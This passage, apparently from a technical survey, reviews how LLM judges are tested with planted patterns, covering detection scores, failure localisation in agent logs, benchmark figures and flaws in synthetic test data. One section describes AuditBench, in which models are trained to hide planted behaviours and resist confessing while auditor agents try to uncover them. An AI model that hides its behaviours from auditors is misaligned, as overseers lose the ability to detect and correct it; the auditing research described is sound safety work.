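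Two judges that both score 90% at a strength of 0.5 can need different fixes. One may flag every shift once robot 7 changes route after 60% of the alarms, which means it just needs slightly more evidence than the detector. The other may stay at 90% even when robot 7 changes route after every alarm. More evidence doesn't help that judge, so the experimenter should check whether it skips part of the log or misreads some event codes.

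A single accuracy figure doesn't show any of this, and it depends on which patterns the experimenter planted. With 200 null records and 200 shifts planted at 0.5, the warehouse judge is right 92.5% of the time, but its accuracy drops to 65% with the same null records and shifts planted at 0.3.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports results by injection strength for a related task, in which a language model says whether researchers have injected a concept into its internal activity. The paper plots how often the model detects an injection separately from how often it names the right concept, with Wilson intervals on both. For one of its two models, the results for weak injections are in an appendix, because the model detected fewer than 25% of them even in the best case. For a judge, the results for weak patterns should be in the main results, since they show which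 patterns could be present even when the judge doesn't report them.

If the judge returns a score instead of a verdict, an experimenter can check whether the score follows the strength of the pattern. *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026) corrupts drone images at three levels of severity and calculates Spearman's rank correlation between severity and score. The correlation is 1 if scores always rise with severity and −1 if they always fall. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge whose scores drop from 9.2 to 9.1 to 9.0 does as well as one whose scores drop from 9 to 5 to 1.

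### Localisation

Most work on localisation is about failed AI agents. The judge has to name the agent that caused the failure and the step where it happened. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) sets out the usual scores. Agent-level accuracy is the share of logs in which the judge names the right agent, and step-level accuracy is the share in which it names the right step. A more lenient version allows a tolerance δ, so that a predicted step t̂ counts as right if it lies close enough to the true step t*:

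|t̂ − t*| ≤ δ

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with random guessing on 184 hand-labelled logs of failed runs. The goal was to find the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. A random guess finds this step in a log of n steps with probability 1/n. GPT-4o read each log in one go, without knowing the answer to the agents' task.

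| | Random guess | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Right agent, automatically generated teams | 29.1% | 51.1% |
| Right agent, hand-built team | 12.0% | 53.4% |
| Right step, automatically generated teams | 19.1% | 13.5% |
| Right step, hand-built team | 4.2% | 3.5% |

GPT-4o was much better than chance at naming the agent but no better than chance at naming the step. When it read the logs one step at a time, it found more of the right steps (15.3% and 8.8%) and fewer of the right agents. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar gap on the hand-built team, where GPT-4o named the right agent 59.8% of the time and the right step 6.9% of the time. Agent-level accuracy counts an answer as correct even when the judge blames the right agent for something that agent didn't do wrong.

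Allowing a tolerance also raises the score that guessing would get. On the hand-built team's logs, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o picked a step within five of the correct one in 43.1% of cases. A guess with that tolerance can cover 11 steps, which is more than a third of a 30-step log. The logs ranged from 5 to 130 steps, so the 43.1% should be compared with a chance rate calculated for logs of those lengths. The researchers left the automatically generated teams out of this comparison because their logs had at most ten steps.

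A fixed rule can do far better than a random guess if the labels are usually in the same place. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on three of their data sets. They had replayed the runs to find the step after which the agent could no longer reach its goal. In one collection, only 66 of 596 failures had such a step. In the rest, the agent had just given up, so the label went to the point where it gave up, which is normally at the end. On the failures with a confirmed step, the last-step rule performed near chance.

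They therefore report positional lift, which is the judge's accuracy minus that of the best fixed rule (first, middle or last step). To avoid overstating the rule's accuracy, they choose the rule on one half of the runs and score it on the other. GPT-4o had a negative lift on all three of those data sets, partly because it named an early cause where the label marked the point of giving up. Mistral-Small-24B, an open model, made the same mistake, but after the researchers explained the labeling convention to it, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one data set and from 5% to 31% on another. A low score can therefore mean that the judge is using a different definition of "the step" from the one in the answer key, so the prompt should state the definition.

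Newer methods report higher figures. *BLADE* (2026) identifies the right step in 57.6% of cases and the right agent in 66.8%, averaged over five sets of natural and injected failures. Judging how good these results are requires knowing how a fixed rule would score on the same five sets.

In a toy environment, the experimenter chooses when the event happens and can make a fixed guess almost useless. If robot 7 drives through a closed aisle in one of the shift's 960 windows, chosen at random, always guessing the same window is right about 0.1% of the time. If the window is always drawn from the last hour, a fixed guess from that hour is right 0.8% of the time.

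Robot 7's reaction to alarms has no single location in the log, because alarms only change the probability that it changes route. Some of its route changes after alarms would have happened anyway, and the log doesn't show which ones. The judge can still name the two robots involved. A blind guess among the 132 ordered pairs is right 0.8% of the time. But if only robot 4 raises alarms, the judge only has to guess which robot reacts, and a blind guess is right one time in eleven.

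This score should count the planted shifts that the judge misses. Suppose the judge flags 180 of 200 planted shifts and names the right pair in 153 of them. That is 85% of the planted shifts it flagged, but 76.5% of all planted shifts. The 76.5% figure is fairer for comparing judges, because a cautious judge could score well on the 85% measure by flagging only the most obvious shifts.

### Description

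A full description of the warehouse rule says that in the 30 seconds after an alarm from robot 4, robot 7 changes route about half the time instead of a fifth. A judge could word this in many ways, so a program can't just look for one exact sentence. *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a benchmark that compares the words of a proposed rule with those of a reference rule. Word overlap would give high marks to "robot 4 changes route after an alarm from robot 7", even though it swaps the robots.

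According to the survey, researchers therefore usually ask people or another language model whether a description is right. In *DiscoveryBench* (2024), a version of GPT-4 breaks the proposed and true hypotheses into parts and compares the context, the variables and the relationship between the variables. A relationship earns 100 points if it matches exactly, 50 if it is broader but includes the true one, and 0 otherwise. "Robot 7 reacts to alarms" would probably get 50. *Agentics 2.0* (2026) still uses an LLM to score this benchmark.

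A second judge now marks the first, so it must be checked too. This problem is less serious than it sounds, because comparing two short rules is much easier than reading thousands of log lines, and the experimenter can test the second judge with planted answers. Half of the test descriptions might be paraphrases of the true rule and half altered copies, with the robots swapped or "more likely" changed to "less likely". Huang and colleagues used human experts for this check in their study of altered scientific laws.

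A harder problem is that the first judge may find something true that nobody planted, such as a link between congestion and late deliveries, and a comparison with the planted rule will mark it wrong. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) gives this as one reason why matching against a fixed list of answers isn't enough. It builds simulated worlds with known causes, where the experimenter can test an unexpected claim by changing the supposed cause and running the simulation again.

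**Forced choice.** The experimenter can do without a second judge by having the first one choose from a list of rules, exactly one of which is true. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) uses sixteen candidate hypotheses for each scientific question, so a guess is right 6.25% of the time. With eight candidates in the warehouse example, guessing would get about 25 of 200 shifts right (12.5%). A judge would need at least 34 right to make luck an unlikely explanation, since guessing would do that well less than 5% of the time.

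The wrong rules on the list have to be plausible. They might reverse the direction, swap the robots, or attribute the pattern to congestion. If only one rule sounds like something a warehouse engineer would write, the judge can choose it without reading the log. The experimenter can check for this by giving the judge the list alone, which should result in a score no better than chance (12.5%). Choosing from a list is also easier than describing the pattern, because a judge may recognise a rule that it would never have found unprompted.

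**Predicting held-out events.** Alternatively, the experimenter can test whether the description predicts events in shifts that the judge hasn't seen. Researchers who study the inside of language models already score descriptions this way. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) describes OpenAI's original method, in which one model writes a description of what makes an artificial neuron respond, and another uses it to predict the neuron's response to new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses, a measure that *NeuronScope* (2026) still uses.

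In the warehouse, a short program could turn the description into a probability for each window. The Brier score then measures the error as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a change of route, 0 for none). For windows that start with an alarm, the correct description predicts 0.5 and has an expected error of 0.25, while someone who doesn't know the rule and predicts the ordinary 0.2 has an expected error of 0.34. Over the whole shift, the two errors are almost the same, 0.164 and 0.168, because only 40 of the 960 windows start with an alarm. The score should therefore cover the alarm windows separately.

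If a language model makes the predictions, it may do well without the description, since it can guess that robots change route when something is in the way. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) tests for this in the study of neurons by training the same small predictor with the description left blank. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compares two tests, picking out the passages that fit a description and judging whether the right words in a passage are marked. A description that captures the words but not the context does well only on the second test. A warehouse description could likewise get the alarms right but miss that robot 7 reacts only when it carries a shelf, so the held-out shifts should include enough alarm windows in which it carries a shelf and enough in which it doesn't.

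A description can predict behavior well and still be wrong about the cause. In the earlier congestion example, "robot 7 reacts to robot 4's alarms" is false but would predict the changes of route well. The experimenter can test the description by running new shifts in which robot 4 raises alarms at random times. Robot 7's rate of changing route after an alarm will drop back to 0.2 if congestion was the cause, and stay high if robot 7 reacts to the alarms.

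### Testing the scores on simulated judges

Researchers can also test the scores by simulating judges whose quality they set. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three judges with random error rates, which were used to rank five chatbots by how often they broke a rule. Choosing the judge with the highest J found the one that was best at this ranking in 75.2% of the simulations, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1, a common average of precision and sensitivity.

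Amram and colleagues, at IBM, built LaaJMeter for cases where nobody has labels for individual answers, only a rough idea that one model is better than another. The simulation uses only numbers, with no text or language models. It starts with a model that has a true score between 0 and 30 on each of 100 tasks. These scores follow the distribution of scores that a real judge gave to translated computer code. To make a slightly better model, the program moves each score up or down by one point, with odds that raise the average by 0.5. Twenty such steps up and twenty down give 41 models, and the distance between two models is the number of steps between them.

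Ten simulated judges then score the models. All ten are accurate on 20 easy tasks. The other 80 tasks form ten groups of eight, each representing a difficulty such as uncommon commands. Judge L1 is inaccurate on one group, L2 on two, and so on up to L10, which is inaccurate on all ten. When a judge is accurate on a task, it reports the true score plus noise drawn from a normal distribution, N(0, 1). On the groups where it is inaccurate, it adds a fixed bias drawn from N(0, 2) and noise drawn from N(0, 5). The researchers therefore know that L1 is the best judge and L10 the worst, and can check which statistics reflect this.

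| Statistic | Distance between models | L1 (best judge) | L10 (worst judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test, p-value | 1 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| t-test, p-value | 4 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Kendall's tau | 10 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Better model scores at least as high | 1 | 64.8% | 57.2% |
| Better model scores at least as high | 10 | 94.4% | 79.9% |

The t-test checks whether a judge gives the better model a significantly higher average. Once the models are four steps apart (two points out of 30), even L10 passes easily, because its noise mostly cancels out over 100 tasks and its biases affect both models equally. A pass therefore shows that the models differ but gives little information about the judge.

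Kendall's tau compares how the judge's scores for the two models rank each pair of tasks. It is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Tau depends much more on the quality of the judge than on the distance between the models, and Amram and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 0.70 to separate good judges from bad ones. This threshold only works for models of similar quality, because even L1 falls below it at distances of 9 and 10.

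A more basic weakness of tau, which the simulation doesn't test, is that it measures only whether the judge ranks the tasks consistently. A judge can do that while scoring the wrong thing. If a judge scored every translation by the length of the original code, both models would get identical scores for each task and tau would be 1. Planted faults would reveal the problem, because adding a fault wouldn't change the judge's scores.

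The last statistic in the table is the share of tasks on which the judge scores the better model at least as high as the worse one. It separates good judges from bad only if we know how many steps apart the models are, because L3 reaches about 80% with models four steps apart and L10 reaches about the same with models ten steps apart. The statistic also counts ties as correct. Ties practically never happen in the simulation, because the noise isn't limited to whole numbers, but real judges often give whole-number scores, so they can tie. A judge that gave every answer the same score would get 100%.

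## What judges have recovered in planted tests

Tests with planted answers have produced uneven results. One judge was right about 197 of 200 simulated tool responses, while models that search data for hidden rules often recover fewer than half of those rules. Judges do best when the prompt states a rule and a single line of the record breaks it, and worse when they have to decide what counts as an error. Rules that show up only across many records are the hardest to find.

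In several of these studies, the model is an analyst that can run code or ask for more data, rather than a judge that reads a finished record. Their percentages don't transfer directly to a judge, but the studies help show which patterns are hard.

### Responses that break a written rule

In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) created 73,883 made-up software tools for training AI agents. When an agent calls a tool, for example to change a flight, a language model reads the tool's specification and invents the response, because there is no real program to run. Some of these responses are wrong, so a judge reads the specification, the call and the response, and decides whether the response is correct.

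The judge was tested on 200 pairs of calls and responses, most of them deliberately mismatched, and the results were checked by hand. Some of the faulty responses accept a call that breaks the tool's rules. In one example from the paper, the call asks for figures from a period that ends before it starts, and the tool returns data anyway. The judge was correct on 197 of the 200 pairs, or 98.5% (95% interval 95.7% to 99.5%). The design called for two or three pairs of each faulty type and one of each sound type, so a judge that called everything faulty would have scored about 67% to 75%.

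The paper's main result is that the judge graded 680 of 698 responses correctly, or 97%. That total includes another 498 responses that a program could grade because the correct answer was already on file. These add little evidence of the judge's accuracy, because about 98% of them were correct. A judge that passed every response would have scored slightly higher on them than the real one, which made 15 errors (97.0% accuracy). The researchers describe nine of the 15 as "overly strict" and don't count them as genuine misclassifications.

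The paper also reports a false positive rate of 0%. This probably means that the judge never passed a bad response, which is the error the researchers most wanted to avoid. It can't mean that the judge never rejected a good response, since the nine overly strict verdicts did that. The paper doesn't give separate error counts for good and bad responses, so J can't be calculated from it.

The task also suits a judge because the record is short, the specification contains the rules, and one comparison is usually enough to decide. The researchers had refined the prompt on handmade examples until the judge reliably caught each type of error, so the test measures how well it recognises new cases of familiar errors. The pipeline ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which was presumably the judge too. In the invented warehouse, the nearest equivalent is a robot that drives through an aisle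 on the list of closed aisles.

### Errors in ordinary answers

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports a large early test of judges on ordinary answers to questions, which come with no specification to check them against. GPT-4 Turbo answered 500 prompts and then damaged its own answers in 22 specified ways, such as changing a number, using the wrong formula or misspelling words. Students read the edited answers and decided which ones deserved a lower score. The final set has 1,884 damaged answers and 516 with edits, such as paraphrases, that shouldn't affect the score.

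On average, the judges failed to register the damage in more than half of the cases. The results for GPT-4 Turbo as the judge depended heavily on the prompt and the type of error:

| Prompt for GPT-4 Turbo | Factual errors noticed | Reasoning errors noticed | Harmless edits left alone | J, factual | J, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a score and an explanation | 46% | 75% | 71% | 0.17 | 0.46 |
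| The same, with a rubric | 27% | 67% | 96% | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Choose the better of two answers, with rules and a criterion | 58% | 68% | 72% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Compare with a reference answer | 89% | 96% | 63% | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The judge "noticed" an error if it scored the damaged answer lower than the original, judged the original better in a direct comparison, or gave the damaged answer less than full marks when the judge had a reference. The two J columns are calculated from the paper's rates and are approximate, because the paper doesn't separate the harmless edits by type of task.

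GPT-4 Turbo found more errors with a simple prompt than with a rubric, as Doddapaneni and colleagues concluded, but it also changed its verdict on 29% of the harmless edits, compared with 4% with the rubric. J is higher with the rubric for both factual and reasoning errors. The rubric seems to have made the judge less likely to change its score, whether or not an edit introduced an error. The rubric also used a scale of only 1 to 3, which leaves little room for a small deduction, and widening the scale to 5 points helped slightly.

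Llama 3 70B is a more extreme case. With a reference answer to compare against, it gave full marks to only 1% to 5% of the damaged answers, and the researchers wrote that it "surprisingly outperforms all others". But it also gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless edits, so its J for factual errors was about 0.12, close to that of a judge that flags everything. The researchers had noticed this severity when reading some of its verdicts, and ran the harmless edits to check it.

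Giving GPT-4 Turbo a reference answer nearly doubled the share of factual errors it noticed. The reference made less difference to reasoning errors, which the judge found fairly often without it. Perhaps this is because a wrong calculation contradicts other lines in the same answer, whereas a wrong date can look fine to a reader who doesn't know the right one. The warehouse judge has a similar problem without the list of closed aisles.

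Judges sometimes described the error in their explanation but gave the damaged answer the same score as the original. Counting these explanations as detections raised the detection rate only slightly. Experimenters should still record both the explanation and the score, because the score alone misses these cases.

GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) at the American research organisation RAND ran a similar but much smaller test with newer judges. Their software makes test sets for any LLM judge. In its "label flip" test, a model rewrites a response so that it clearly breaks the rubric but keeps the same topic and structure, which should make the judge reverse its verdict.

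The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. On average, they gave the right verdict on 63.3% of the rewritten responses from HarmBench, a test of harmful content, and on 50.0% of those from FORTRESS, which covers risks to national security and public safety. Their individual scores on FORTRESS ranged from 30% to 70%, but with only ten responses, four equally good judges could easily differ that much by chance. The low average is harder to dismiss, because Gemini 3 Pro had checked the rewritten responses and a human reviewer found nothing to correct.

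### Violations in agent transcripts

Editing an agent's transcript is harder than editing a single answer because later messages refer to earlier ones. Dev and colleagues divide the work among several models. A planning model reads the transcript and the rubric and lists the messages to change. An editing model rewrites them one at a time, while a summarising model keeps track of the changes so later edits fit. A verifying model can then check whether the finished transcript breaks the rubric. The same process can also edit a transcript until it satisfies the rubric, which produces something close to a null record.

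The researchers tried this on 16 transcripts from AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. A human reviewer had to correct at least one message in 14 of the 16 transcripts with planted violations, but in only 2 of the 16 edited to satisfy the rubric. The researchers mainly blame the safety guardrails of GPT-4o, which made the edits. Planting faults automatically therefore saved less labour here than one might hope, and the most harmful behaviours may be the hardest to plant with an off-the-shelf model.

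| Judge | Planted violations caught | Corrected transcripts passed | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 0.63 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have the same J and the same accuracy (81%), but Gemini raised more false alarms and Claude missed more violations. Someone who planned to check every flag by hand would prefer Gemini, because they could dismiss the false alarms but wouldn't see violations the judge had not flagged. Combining the best three judges gave 90.6% accuracy, the same as GPT-4o or Llama alone.

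Sixteen transcripts are too few to rank the judges. The 95% interval is 64% to 97% for a judge that caught 14 of 16 violations, and 44% to 86% for one that caught 11. If Claude missed the same two violations as GPT-4o and three more, the two judges differed on only three transcripts. Two equally good judges that differed on three transcripts would have all three differences favour the same judge a quarter of the time. The test does suggest that these judges catch most planted violations in transcripts, since each of the four caught at least 11.

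Dev and colleagues included Claude Opus 4.5 because Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave a score that didn't match its own reasoning on these transcripts. None of the other models they tried on the transcripts, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, showed this fault. Doddapaneni and colleagues had found the same fault in older judges.

### Edits that shouldn't matter

A judge may also react to changes unrelated to the planted fault. Dev and colleagues tested this by adding blank lines, extra spaces or indentation, by paraphrasing, and by making the text longer or shorter. They also gave the judges exact copies. The scores below show how often a verdict matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges. The third benchmark, PERSUADE, has judges mark school essays from 1 to 6.

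| Change to the text | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Layout (average of three tests) | 78.3% | 55.6% | 42.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer version | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |

The researchers conclude that layout changes disturb judges more than wording changes do, except on FORTRESS. The table supports this only for HarmBench, where the score fell from 68.2% on exact copies to 55.6% after layout changes. On PERSUADE, the judges did no better on exact copies than on essays with a new layout, so layout can't explain their errors. They struggled to give the exact score out of six in both cases. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing did far more harm than layout changes.

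Small samples explain some of this. The judges scored higher on the longer HarmBench responses than on exact copies, although padding a response shouldn't make it easier to judge, so a gap of eight or nine points can evidently arise by chance here. Giving planted and null records the same layout is still safer, because at least some judges seem to react to layout. The comparison with exact copies is also worth keeping, because without it every error on a reformatted record looks like a reaction to the format.

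PERSUADE also shows how much judges' measured accuracy depends on what counts as a correct answer. In one test, a model wrote new essays intended to deserve each mark from 1 to 6. The judges gave exactly the intended mark 58% to 77% of the time, but their average error was only 0.23 to 0.48 points. Their marks also correlated strongly with the intended ones (0.90 to 0.96), so they could rank the essays well.

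### Rules hidden in data

The tests above plant a fault in one record. The warehouse judge has a harder task, because robot 7's reaction to robot 4's alarms is a tendency that can't be seen in any single line. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find rules of this sort and put them into words.

In their synthetic tasks, a program first draws the features of each case, such as a student's grades and activities. A planted rule then determines the outcome, for example whether a college admits the student. The rule is either a small decision tree or a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of features into probabilities. The model sees a description of each case in ordinary language along with the outcome, and has to work out both which features matter and how. The score is

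discovery rate = share of true features found × accuracy of the stated relationships

where the second factor covers only the features that the model found. A model that finds three of four features and describes their effects with an average accuracy of 0.8 gets 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

GPT-4o scores accuracy, so the researchers checked it by having two people score 100 of the same comparisons. On the relationships, GPT-4o agreed with the people less than the people agreed with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.64 against 0.86). This agreement is good enough to detect large drops in accuracy, but not to separate two models a few points apart. The discovery rate also has no penalty for invented rules, so a model can list many plausible ones without lowering its score. Because of this, and because every dataset contains a real rule, the results don't measure false alarms.

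On the simplest tasks, where a single feature decides the outcome, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason recovered 93.8% of the rules and GPT-4o mini recovered 75.0%. On the most complex decision trees, the best model recovered 38.8%. The models used a procedure called HypoGeniC, which had them propose rules, scored those rules on labelled examples, and prompted them for new ones where the old ones failed. A judge wouldn't normally get this help, so one that reads each log once would probably do worse with the same model.

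All four models in that study are now old. *Searching for What Matters* uses a newer one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on larger data. Its benchmark has 15 tables, each with 53 to 65 variables and 1 million to 10 million rows. Together, the tables contain 351 planted causes of some outcome. For example, customers who haven't bought anything for more than 47 days might be six percentage points more likely to leave. The model isn't told how many causes there are or which variables to look at.

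| Set-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Planted causes recovered | Claims that held up when tested |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without code | 33% | 18% |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 39% | 31% |
| HypAgent, the researchers' own agent | 51% | 47% |

In each round, HypAgent's model suggests variables that might matter, and a program measures how much of the variation in the outcome each one explains in a sample of the data. The agent takes the best candidate and queries the full table to find where the effect applies, how large it is, and whether another variable could explain it. It then subtracts what the accepted claim explains from the outcome and starts the next round on what remains. Without the detailed queries, it would recover only about 15% of the causes.

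The no-code model may have recovered a third of the planted causes, despite being unable to test its ideas against the data, because Claude Opus 4.8 proposed those causes and a model from the same family may well produce the same ideas. Fewer than a fifth of the no-code model's claims held up, so most were presumably guesses based on plausibility. An LLM judge that reads a warehouse log without running any code could guess in the same way.

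In 53 of its 172 misses, HypAgent never found the relevant variable. In 87 it found the variable but described the wrong kind of relationship, and in the other 32 it got the size of the effect wrong. So it had found the right variable in 69% of the misses. The scoring is strict about size, requiring a claim to be within 10% of the true effect (between 5.4 and 6.6 points for the six-point effect above). But even if all 32 wrong sizes counted as correct, the agent would still miss 40% of the causes.

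The statistical methods in the comparison recovered at most 5% of the causes. This is weaker evidence against statistical methods than it seems, because they do well when someone tells them what to test but don't produce a claim with a condition and a size by themselves.

### Behaviours planted in models

Researchers can also plant a behaviour in a model, and an auditor must then elicit it before anyone can recognise it. *AuditBench* contains 56 models with hidden behaviours, some subtle and some obvious. An investigator agent uses a set of tools to question each model and tries to identify its hidden behaviour.

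Tools that did well on their own often failed to help the agent. The most useful tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model under study. Tools that examine the model's internal activity could also help, but the agent did best with tools that needed only the model's inputs and outputs.

The method of planting also made a large difference. The agent had more success with models trained on synthetic documents than with those trained on example conversations, and better training against confessing made the behaviours even harder to find. An experimenter who planted behaviours only through documents would therefore overestimate the auditor.

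These results depend on both getting a model to show its planted behaviour and recognising that behaviour when it appears. A judge that reads finished transcripts needs only to recognise it. To test recognition alone, an experimenter would have to save the conversations and label each one.

### What makes recovery fall

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on this question because they changed one aspect of their planted rules at a time. The table shows the discovery rate for two of their models. In the noise tests, they randomly changed up to 30% of the outcomes, and in the distractor tests, they added up to ten irrelevant features.

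| Planted rule | DeepSeek's Llama model | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, no noise, no distractors | 93.8% | 75.0% |
| With noise in the outcomes | 40.0% | 36.2% |
| With distractors | 38.3% | 41.7% |

Noise reduces the models' recovery of rules by more than the loss of evidence can explain, at least when the rules are simple. Suppose only students with an A in maths get in, and 30% of the outcomes are then reversed. This leaves 70% of the students with an A getting in, and 30% of the others. With 100 students in each group, the gap of 40 points has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so a simple count would find it easily. The evidence was in the data, but the models didn't use it well. The warehouse rule is similarly noisy, because robot 7 ignores half of the alarms and often changes route without one.

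*Searching for What Matters* also finds that irrelevant material lowers performance. HypAgent's F1 score fell from 0.61 to 0.45 when the tables grew from 50 variables to 100. The score rose from 0.47 with five planted causes to about 0.63 with fifty. It also rose with more data, from 0.44 with ten thousand rows to 0.61 with ten million, but most of the other methods stayed level or got worse. A longer log may therefore do little to help a judge that has no way to use the extra lines.

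A distractor can also be a real pattern that nobody asked about. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) tests for this with pairs of text collections. One collection might be mostly about sport and in English, and the other mostly about art and in French. If the question is how the topics differ, "is in English" is true but counts as wrong. The difference in language is deliberately more obvious than the difference in topic. A warehouse judge might fail the same way by reporting that every robot slows down at noon, which could be true but is unrelated to robot 4's alarms.

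**Complexity.** Rules that combined two features were no harder than rules with one. Two of the models Liu and colleagues tested did better on them, and Llama 3.1 70B rose from 87.5% to 100%. Scores fell only when rules had three or four levels of conditions. In the newer study with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the type of rule mattered more than the number of variables. The better methods recovered 58% to 84% of the effects that depended on a quantity calculated from other variables, such as a ratio. They had more trouble with thresholds, effects limited to one group, and effects that reverse direction when the groups are pooled. The warehouse congestion example is close to this last kind.

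**Expectations.** Some of the planted rules were easy to guess. Without seeing any data, all four models in *HypoBench* recovered more than half of the simplest rules about college admissions and shoe sales, but less than a fifth of those about voting and personality. With data, several models reached 100% on admissions and shoe sales, while the best results on voting and personality were 66.7% and 48.3%.

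The researchers then reversed the admissions rules, so that students with an F in maths got in. Three of the four models could still find the simplest of these rules. On the more complex ones, the average score fell below 15%, and Qwen 2.5 72B dropped to 0% when there were many distractors.

Newer models still have this problem. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 were among the models that rarely recovered the complete altered laws.

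## Faults and shortcuts in the synthetic data

The error rates from a planted test are reliable only if the records are sound. Faulty records can make a good judge's error rates look high. If planted and null records differ in some way unrelated to the pattern, a judge can tell them apart without finding the pattern, so even a bad judge can have low error rates.

### A limit of five tokens

Ballı compared how well judges work in Turkish and in English. Given the openings of Turkish encyclopedia articles, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote two answers about each, one faithful to the text and one that contradicted it. Three judges then had to pick the faithful answer. The English pairs came from HaluEval, an existing public benchmark.

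One of the judges, GLM-5.2, scored about 0.64 in Turkish and 0.96 in English. Its Turkish score was low both in a first test with 50 items (0.54) and in a later one with 500 (95% interval 0.60 to 0.68). GLM seemed to have particular trouble with DeepSeek's wrong answers, since it scored 0.61 on 200 items by DeepSeek but 1.00 when Ballı had Gemini write the answers instead. Before that comparison, GLM's training, which seemed to have been mostly on Chinese and English, was a plausible explanation for the low Turkish score.

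Ballı read DeepSeek's wrong answers in Turkish and found none usable. Of the answers, 81.0% began with a cut-off pleasantry such as "Of course", 12.2% repeated the correct answer word for word, and the rest were other fragments.

The program had limited everything DeepSeek wrote to five tokens. That is enough for a judge's reply of "A" or "B", but it cuts off a paragraph after about two words. Gemini's answers went through separate code without this limit. Ballı raised the limit to 300 tokens and told the model to leave out openings like "of course". After that, 98.8% of the wrong answers were valid, and GLM's score on DeepSeek's items rose to 1.00. The new test had only 80 items, but a perfect score on that many still puts the true rate above about 95%, so little of the 32-point gap can have been real.

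The paper calls this score "selection accuracy", although its methods section defines selection as how often a judge makes the same choice when the option labels change. The conclusion holds whichever the score measures, because GLM's rate of choosing the faithful answer, measured separately, rose from 0.845 to 0.99.

The usual checks didn't help because they used the same faulty items. A larger sample only narrowed the interval around a wrong number. Changing the generator showed, correctly, that the result depended on which model wrote the answers, but it didn't show why. Ballı had noticed that DeepSeek's answers averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45, and made this part of the explanation, reasoning that short answers contain little information and so should hurt the weakest judge most. A majority vote of the three judges was right 96.2% of the time on the faulty items, so looking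 only at the vote would not have revealed the problem.

The fault also distorted a real effect. As a judge, DeepSeek chose the version of an answer with a bullet point in front 43% of the time when the answer had one or two words, and 81% of the time when it had 16 or more. Someone with only the truncated answers would have concluded that DeepSeek slightly prefers plain text.

### Checking that the pattern is there

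Software testers call the underlying difficulty the test oracle problem. An oracle is a procedure that decides whether a program's output is correct, and many programs have no easy one. Deterministic edits can be checked with a string comparison, which caught every edit Ballı had let fail on purpose. The comparison needs no model or human reader, and it can't miss a failure of this kind because the two strings are identical.

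A wrong answer that a model writes from scratch has no original to compare it with, so someone has to read a short one to find out whether it is complete or cut off. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items from every combination of generator, language and prompt before calculating any statistics. If a share p of the items is faulty, the number needed to see at least one faulty item with probability C is

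n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item, a reader needs to check 13 items if 30% are faulty, 21 if 20% are, and 44 if 10% are. The advice therefore works for gross faults like the truncation, but if 5% of items are faulty, a reader of 20 has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. A program can check the whole set, though more crudely, by reporting the average item length and the share of items identical to the correct answer.

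Reading the log is less useful in the invented warehouse, because no line looks wrong whether or not robot 7's rule is working. Suppose the programmer wrote the 30-second window in milliseconds by mistake, so that the rule never takes effect. The reference detector would reveal the mistake by flagging only about nine of the 200 shifts planted at a strength of 0.5, when it should flag about 198.

A fault can also take place as planned and have no visible effect. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) injected 9,152 faults into a test version of a train-ticket website with 50 small services. They kept the 1,430 cases (16%) that passed their checks, which required an effect that users would notice, such as failed or slow requests. If the other injections left nothing in the logs either, a perfect judge tested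 on all 9,152 would have a sensitivity of only 16%. However, the filter also removes faults that users wouldn't notice but that a careful judge might have found in the logs.

### Telling records apart without the pattern

The warehouse simulation, as described so far, contains a shortcut. Robot 7 changes route more often after alarms in the planted shifts, which raises its total to about 204 changes per shift, from 192. A rule could ignore the alarms and flag every shift in which robot 7 changes route at least 199 times. If the windows are independent, this rule flags about 67% of the planted shifts and 30% of the null ones, which gives a J of 0.37.

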